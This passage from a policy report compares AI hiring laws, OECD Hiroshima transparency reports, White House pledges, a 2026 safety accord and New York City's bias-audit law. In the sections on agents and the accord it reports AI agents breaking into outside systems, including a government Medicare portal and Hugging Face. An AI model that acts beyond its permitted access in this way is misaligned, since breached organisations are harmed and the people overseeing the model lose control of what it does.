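| United Kingdom | Company: information, a way to challenge the decision, human intervention | ICO; equality regulator | Challenge the decision; sue in an employment tribunal |
| China | Company: impact assessment, transparent and fair decisions | Internet regulator; labour authorities | Demand an explanation; refuse a fully automated decision; sue for discrimination |
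| Vietnam | Supplier and company: risk management and oversight, if the use is listed as high-risk | Science ministry | Claim compensation for damage, if the use is listed |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Supplier: information for the company. Company: notice, explanation, human review | Attorney general | Correct facts; ask for human review; sue under discrimination law |
| California, from January 2027 | Company, if large enough: notice and information, plus an opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies | Privacy agency; Civil Rights Department | Ask how the software worked; sue under civil rights law |
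| Most other US states | Company: no unlawful discrimination | Federal and state equality agencies | Sue the company and perhaps the supplier |

The AI statutes give her surprisingly little help. In most rows, her strongest option comes from privacy or discrimination law, which doesn't depend on whether the software counts as AI. Colorado's law is more useful because it requires that she be told software was involved, and without knowing that, she has little reason to bring a discrimination claim.

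### Flexible principles or detailed statutes

Supporters of flexible principles can point out that detailed AI statutes have been slow to take effect. The ICO was auditing hiring tools in 2024, while the EU's duties for these tools are still a year away and Colorado replaced its law before any of it took effect. Detailed laws also go out of date. South Korean legislators were proposing rules for AI agents within six months of their Act taking effect, because the Act didn't cover the questions of responsibility that agents raise.

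But the British example is weaker support for flexible principles than it seems, because the ICO's effective audits of suppliers were backed by a detailed data protection statute with large fines. Japan is a better test of flexible principles without penalties, and its AI law gives the applicant nothing to enforce. South Korea's experience also suggests that vague wording doesn't spare companies much trouble, since a quarter of the help desk's queries came from companies that couldn't tell whether a definition covered them. Sun Ji-won, a law professor whom 조 interviewed, wants the test for high-impact AI set in binding law so that companies can predict whether their systems will qualify.

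The strongest objection to detailed statutes is that each added duty attracts more political opponents, which is how Colorado lost its duty to prevent discrimination. The replacement law kept a few specific rights that any employer can understand, which are notice, an explanation, correction and human review. Similar laws could specify what a company must do for an applicant and leave the technical methods to regulators, who can update them more easily. They would still need a duty to check for discrimination in advance, because one applicant asking for a review can't discover that the software rejects most mothers.

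Nobody yet knows which approach helps applicants most. Colorado's and California's rules begin on the same day and differ on this point, so researchers could compare how many rejected applicants in each state ask for an explanation, how many get a human review, and how often the reviewer changes the result. Researchers will learn little from this unless employers keep the figures and regulators ask for them.

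## What voluntary reporting, pledges and mandated audits have achieved

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain kinds of hiring software to publish figures on whom the software selects. AI companies have filed public reports on how they manage risk and have signed two sets of pledges at the White House. These efforts have produced many documents, but there is much less evidence that they have reduced harm.

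### How disclosure might change behaviour

A company that publicly describes its safety tests may run better ones to avoid looking careless. But this only works if someone reads the descriptions and can tell a thorough test from a weak one. And if publishing is voluntary, a company with little to show can publish nothing.

Companies also watch each other. A safety manager who reads that a competitor tests its agents for break-ins can ask for the budget to do the same. This works best if companies answer the same questions in comparable ways.

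Buyers have more leverage. A hospital, for example, can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier shows its test results. But buyers mostly use this leverage to protect themselves. An employer buying software to screen CVs wants good staff and no lawsuits, and the applicants the software rejects have no part in the negotiation.

The deterrent effect of a penalty depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the fine. A 1% chance of a $100,000 fine costs a company $1,000 on average, so a company that thinks only about money will ignore any duty that costs more than that to meet.

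Even where one of these pressures works, the company has to change what it does, and that change has to prevent some harm. A published report is not evidence that either has happened.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD built a voluntary reporting framework around the code and launched it in February 2025. The framework's seven themes cover all 11 actions, from identifying risks to funding safety research. Organisations published 25 reports that year, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

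The first version had 39 questions, mostly open-ended, and no page limit. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler one, which combines tick-boxes with written answers. Model developers, application developers and deployers can now focus on the questions relevant to them (OECD, 2026). The new version also covers AI agents. Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations submitted reports.

#### Who reports and who is absent

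The OECD's public list shows that nine of the 31 organisations are French, seven Japanese, six American and four Canadian, with one each from Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea. No French organisation reported in 2025, so France's G7 presidency and the launch event in Paris probably contributed to the increase. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school reported in both years. Four more organisations reported in November.

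Meta, Nvidia and xAI have never filed a report. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek can't file one, because only organisations based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD Recommendation, are eligible.

Even pledges to report have not reliably predicted which organisations will do so. More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had a report on the list by late November. Those missing included the French developer Mistral AI, as well as Amazon and SoftBank, which had both reported in 2025. They may still report. The OECD had encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September, but its next analysis will include anything it receives by 15 January 2027.

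#### What the reports disclose

Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. According to a summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many organisations used red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models also reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told people when AI was involved, but few had gone beyond trials of watermarks or other technical markers. Engagement with civil society was less developed than with governments and universities.

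The 2026 reports provide initial evidence of how organisations manage agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explained how they account for agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other computer systems that an agent can reach. Some of the other 18 may do so without having mentioned it. Such assessments matter because agents can get into other systems, as OpenAI's agent did with a government portal in the Medicare breach.

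Nobody outside these organisations checks whether the answers are true. OECD staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they don't assess the substance of its answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD can remove an organisation from its website for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report, but it would have to learn of the problem from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, because it does no checks of its own.

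#### The Brookings evaluation

The most thorough outside evaluation of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework comes from a team at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two American research and advocacy organisations. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or might use the framework. They deliberately included organisations that had not reported, whereas earlier studies had mostly heard from those that had. The survey doesn't represent the whole industry, since researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave their affiliation.

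Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. The appendix lists Anthropic's at 10 pages and Microsoft's at 60, but this doesn't show that Microsoft manages risk better. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can later change or delete.

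Most answers were too general to verify. Organisations described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. This was partly because many questions covered whether an organisation does something but not how. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny had the staff to answer in detail, but they gave less detail than others and pointed to documents they had already published.

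The tick-boxes in the 2026 version make it easier to count how many organisations report a practice, but they don't show how much work each one put into it. A company that spent six months on red teaming and one that spent an afternoon can both tick the same box.

Companies have resisted stronger comparison. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an OECD blog post, describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. The researchers then presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo, where several participants strongly objected that rankings could distort incentives and discourage companies from taking part. The objection is reasonable, because a crude score could penalise the company that admits the most problems. But peer pressure can't work without some way to tell good practice from bad, and the lack of one most benefits companies with weak practices.

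The best evidence that reporting changes anything comes from the companies themselves. Several told the interviewers that preparing a report was as valuable as publishing it, because legal, technical and management staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is testimony from companies that volunteered. None of these studies measured whether companies that report cause less harm than companies that don't.

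### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Their promises included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, reporting on capabilities and limitations, and studying risks to society.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs external red teaming. They gave a company a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence in its own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, perhaps partly because it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

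Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The researchers assessed 16 companies on three indicators for this commitment and found evidence for about 8 of 48 possible points, all at five companies. A low score doesn't prove poor security, because companies have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their models. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have less to protect.

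The scores measure what companies disclose. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could keep all its other promises privately and still score zero on them. A company could also get full marks for the seventh commitment without publishing anything about discrimination. That commitment covers research on societal risks, including harmful bias and discrimination, but its four indicators are about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children.

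The scores also cannot show what the pledges caused. The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and large developers might have run bug bounties and published test results anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment, suit each company's role and let the public verify the results. For example, they suggest a report, six months after companies sign, on what each company did and whether it would have done so without the pledge.

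### The accord of September 2026

The White House obtained a new set of pledges on 29 September 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

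- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including any attempt to access systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility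 for safety.

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

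The accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates, and companies are due to have an auditor by New Year's Day. The dates are less useful for judging the quality of the audit. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start up to a month before the minimum standards are due, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor can truthfully confirm that a weak control is operating as intended. Under the four layers, the auditors' findings go to the company's board, with no promise to publish them.

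The accord also leaves a gap in incident reporting. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the British research organisation GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI developers themselves. Legal reporting duties have helped less than one might expect. When OpenAI's agents breached the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Californian officials concluded that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

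A fall in such break-ins during 2027 would be encouraging, but the accord might not be the cause. The incidents had already embarrassed the companies, which also had other reasons to tighten their controls.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023.

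Auditors compare selection rates using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, here called the impact ratio. They must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 80 | 20% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 60 | 20% | 1.00 |
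| Black men | 200 | 40 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.50 |

The ratio is 0.88 for women overall and 0.83 for Black applicants overall, so both would pass the American four-fifths test. But the tool selects Black women at half the rate of everyone else, which is visible only in categories that combine race and sex.

The company can publish this table and keep using the tool, because the law sets no pass mark. Other discrimination law still applies, and the published ratio might help a rejected applicant who sues. The audits don't have to cover age or disability. An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several of a supplier's customers, which may hide a problem at one of them.

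#### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used hiring software at all.

Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides conclusions that people reached by other means. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. A company whose recruiters consider the software's score alongside the CV can claim that the score is only one of several factors, even if the recruiters nearly always follow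 it. An employer that privately finds a ratio of 0.50 has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply.

Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt from the law or breaking it. Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working with the law and found that unclear definitions had also hindered auditors. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime.

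#### The official review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so the low number is weak evidence of compliance. Complaining was also difficult. Operators on the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about hiring tools.

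The department had also checked the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may involve employers that the law doesn't cover, but the difference is too large to give much confidence in the department's checks.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe about $546,500. A $20,000 audit would be cheaper for any employer that saw more than about a 4% chance of the maximum fine. With two complaints in two years, few employers can have thought the risk was that high.

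The law has made public some selection rates that companies would otherwise have kept private. No one knows whether hiring in New York became fairer. The student survey counted postings and the comptroller reviewed enforcement, but neither measured whether the gaps between groups had narrowed. To find out, researchers would need an employer's selection rates from before and after its first audit, and the rates of similar employers outside the city.

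### Governments assessing themselves

The OECD and UNESCO also measure what governments have done with the principles they endorsed. The OECD says its OECD.AI Index assesses countries' progress in implementing the OECD Recommendation. Comparison with other countries may embarrass a slow government into acting or help a ministry justify its budget. But half of the Recommendation consists of policies such as funding research and widening access to computing power, and a country could make progress on those without protecting benefit claimants from faulty algorithms. The OECD is also mostly assessing its own members.

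UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023, is more a diagnosis than a ranking. A national team works with UNESCO to answer questions about a country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure, which leads to a report with recommendations. Dozens of governments have taken part, including many in Africa and Latin America, regions that studies of AI principles have mostly overlooked.

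Chile was one of the first countries to complete a UNESCO assessment. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and UNESCO presented both as responses to its recommendations. The assessment may well have influenced them. But Chile had adopted its first AI policy in 2021, and members of its Congress had proposed an AI bill in 2023, so some of this would probably have happened anyway.

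A readiness assessment can show that a country has a data protection authority, but finding out whether public bodies use AI safely requires inspecting the systems themselves. The Netherlands has adhered to the OECD Recommendation since 2019 and has a public register of government algorithms, but its Court of Audit found that many government AI systems had no risk assessment.
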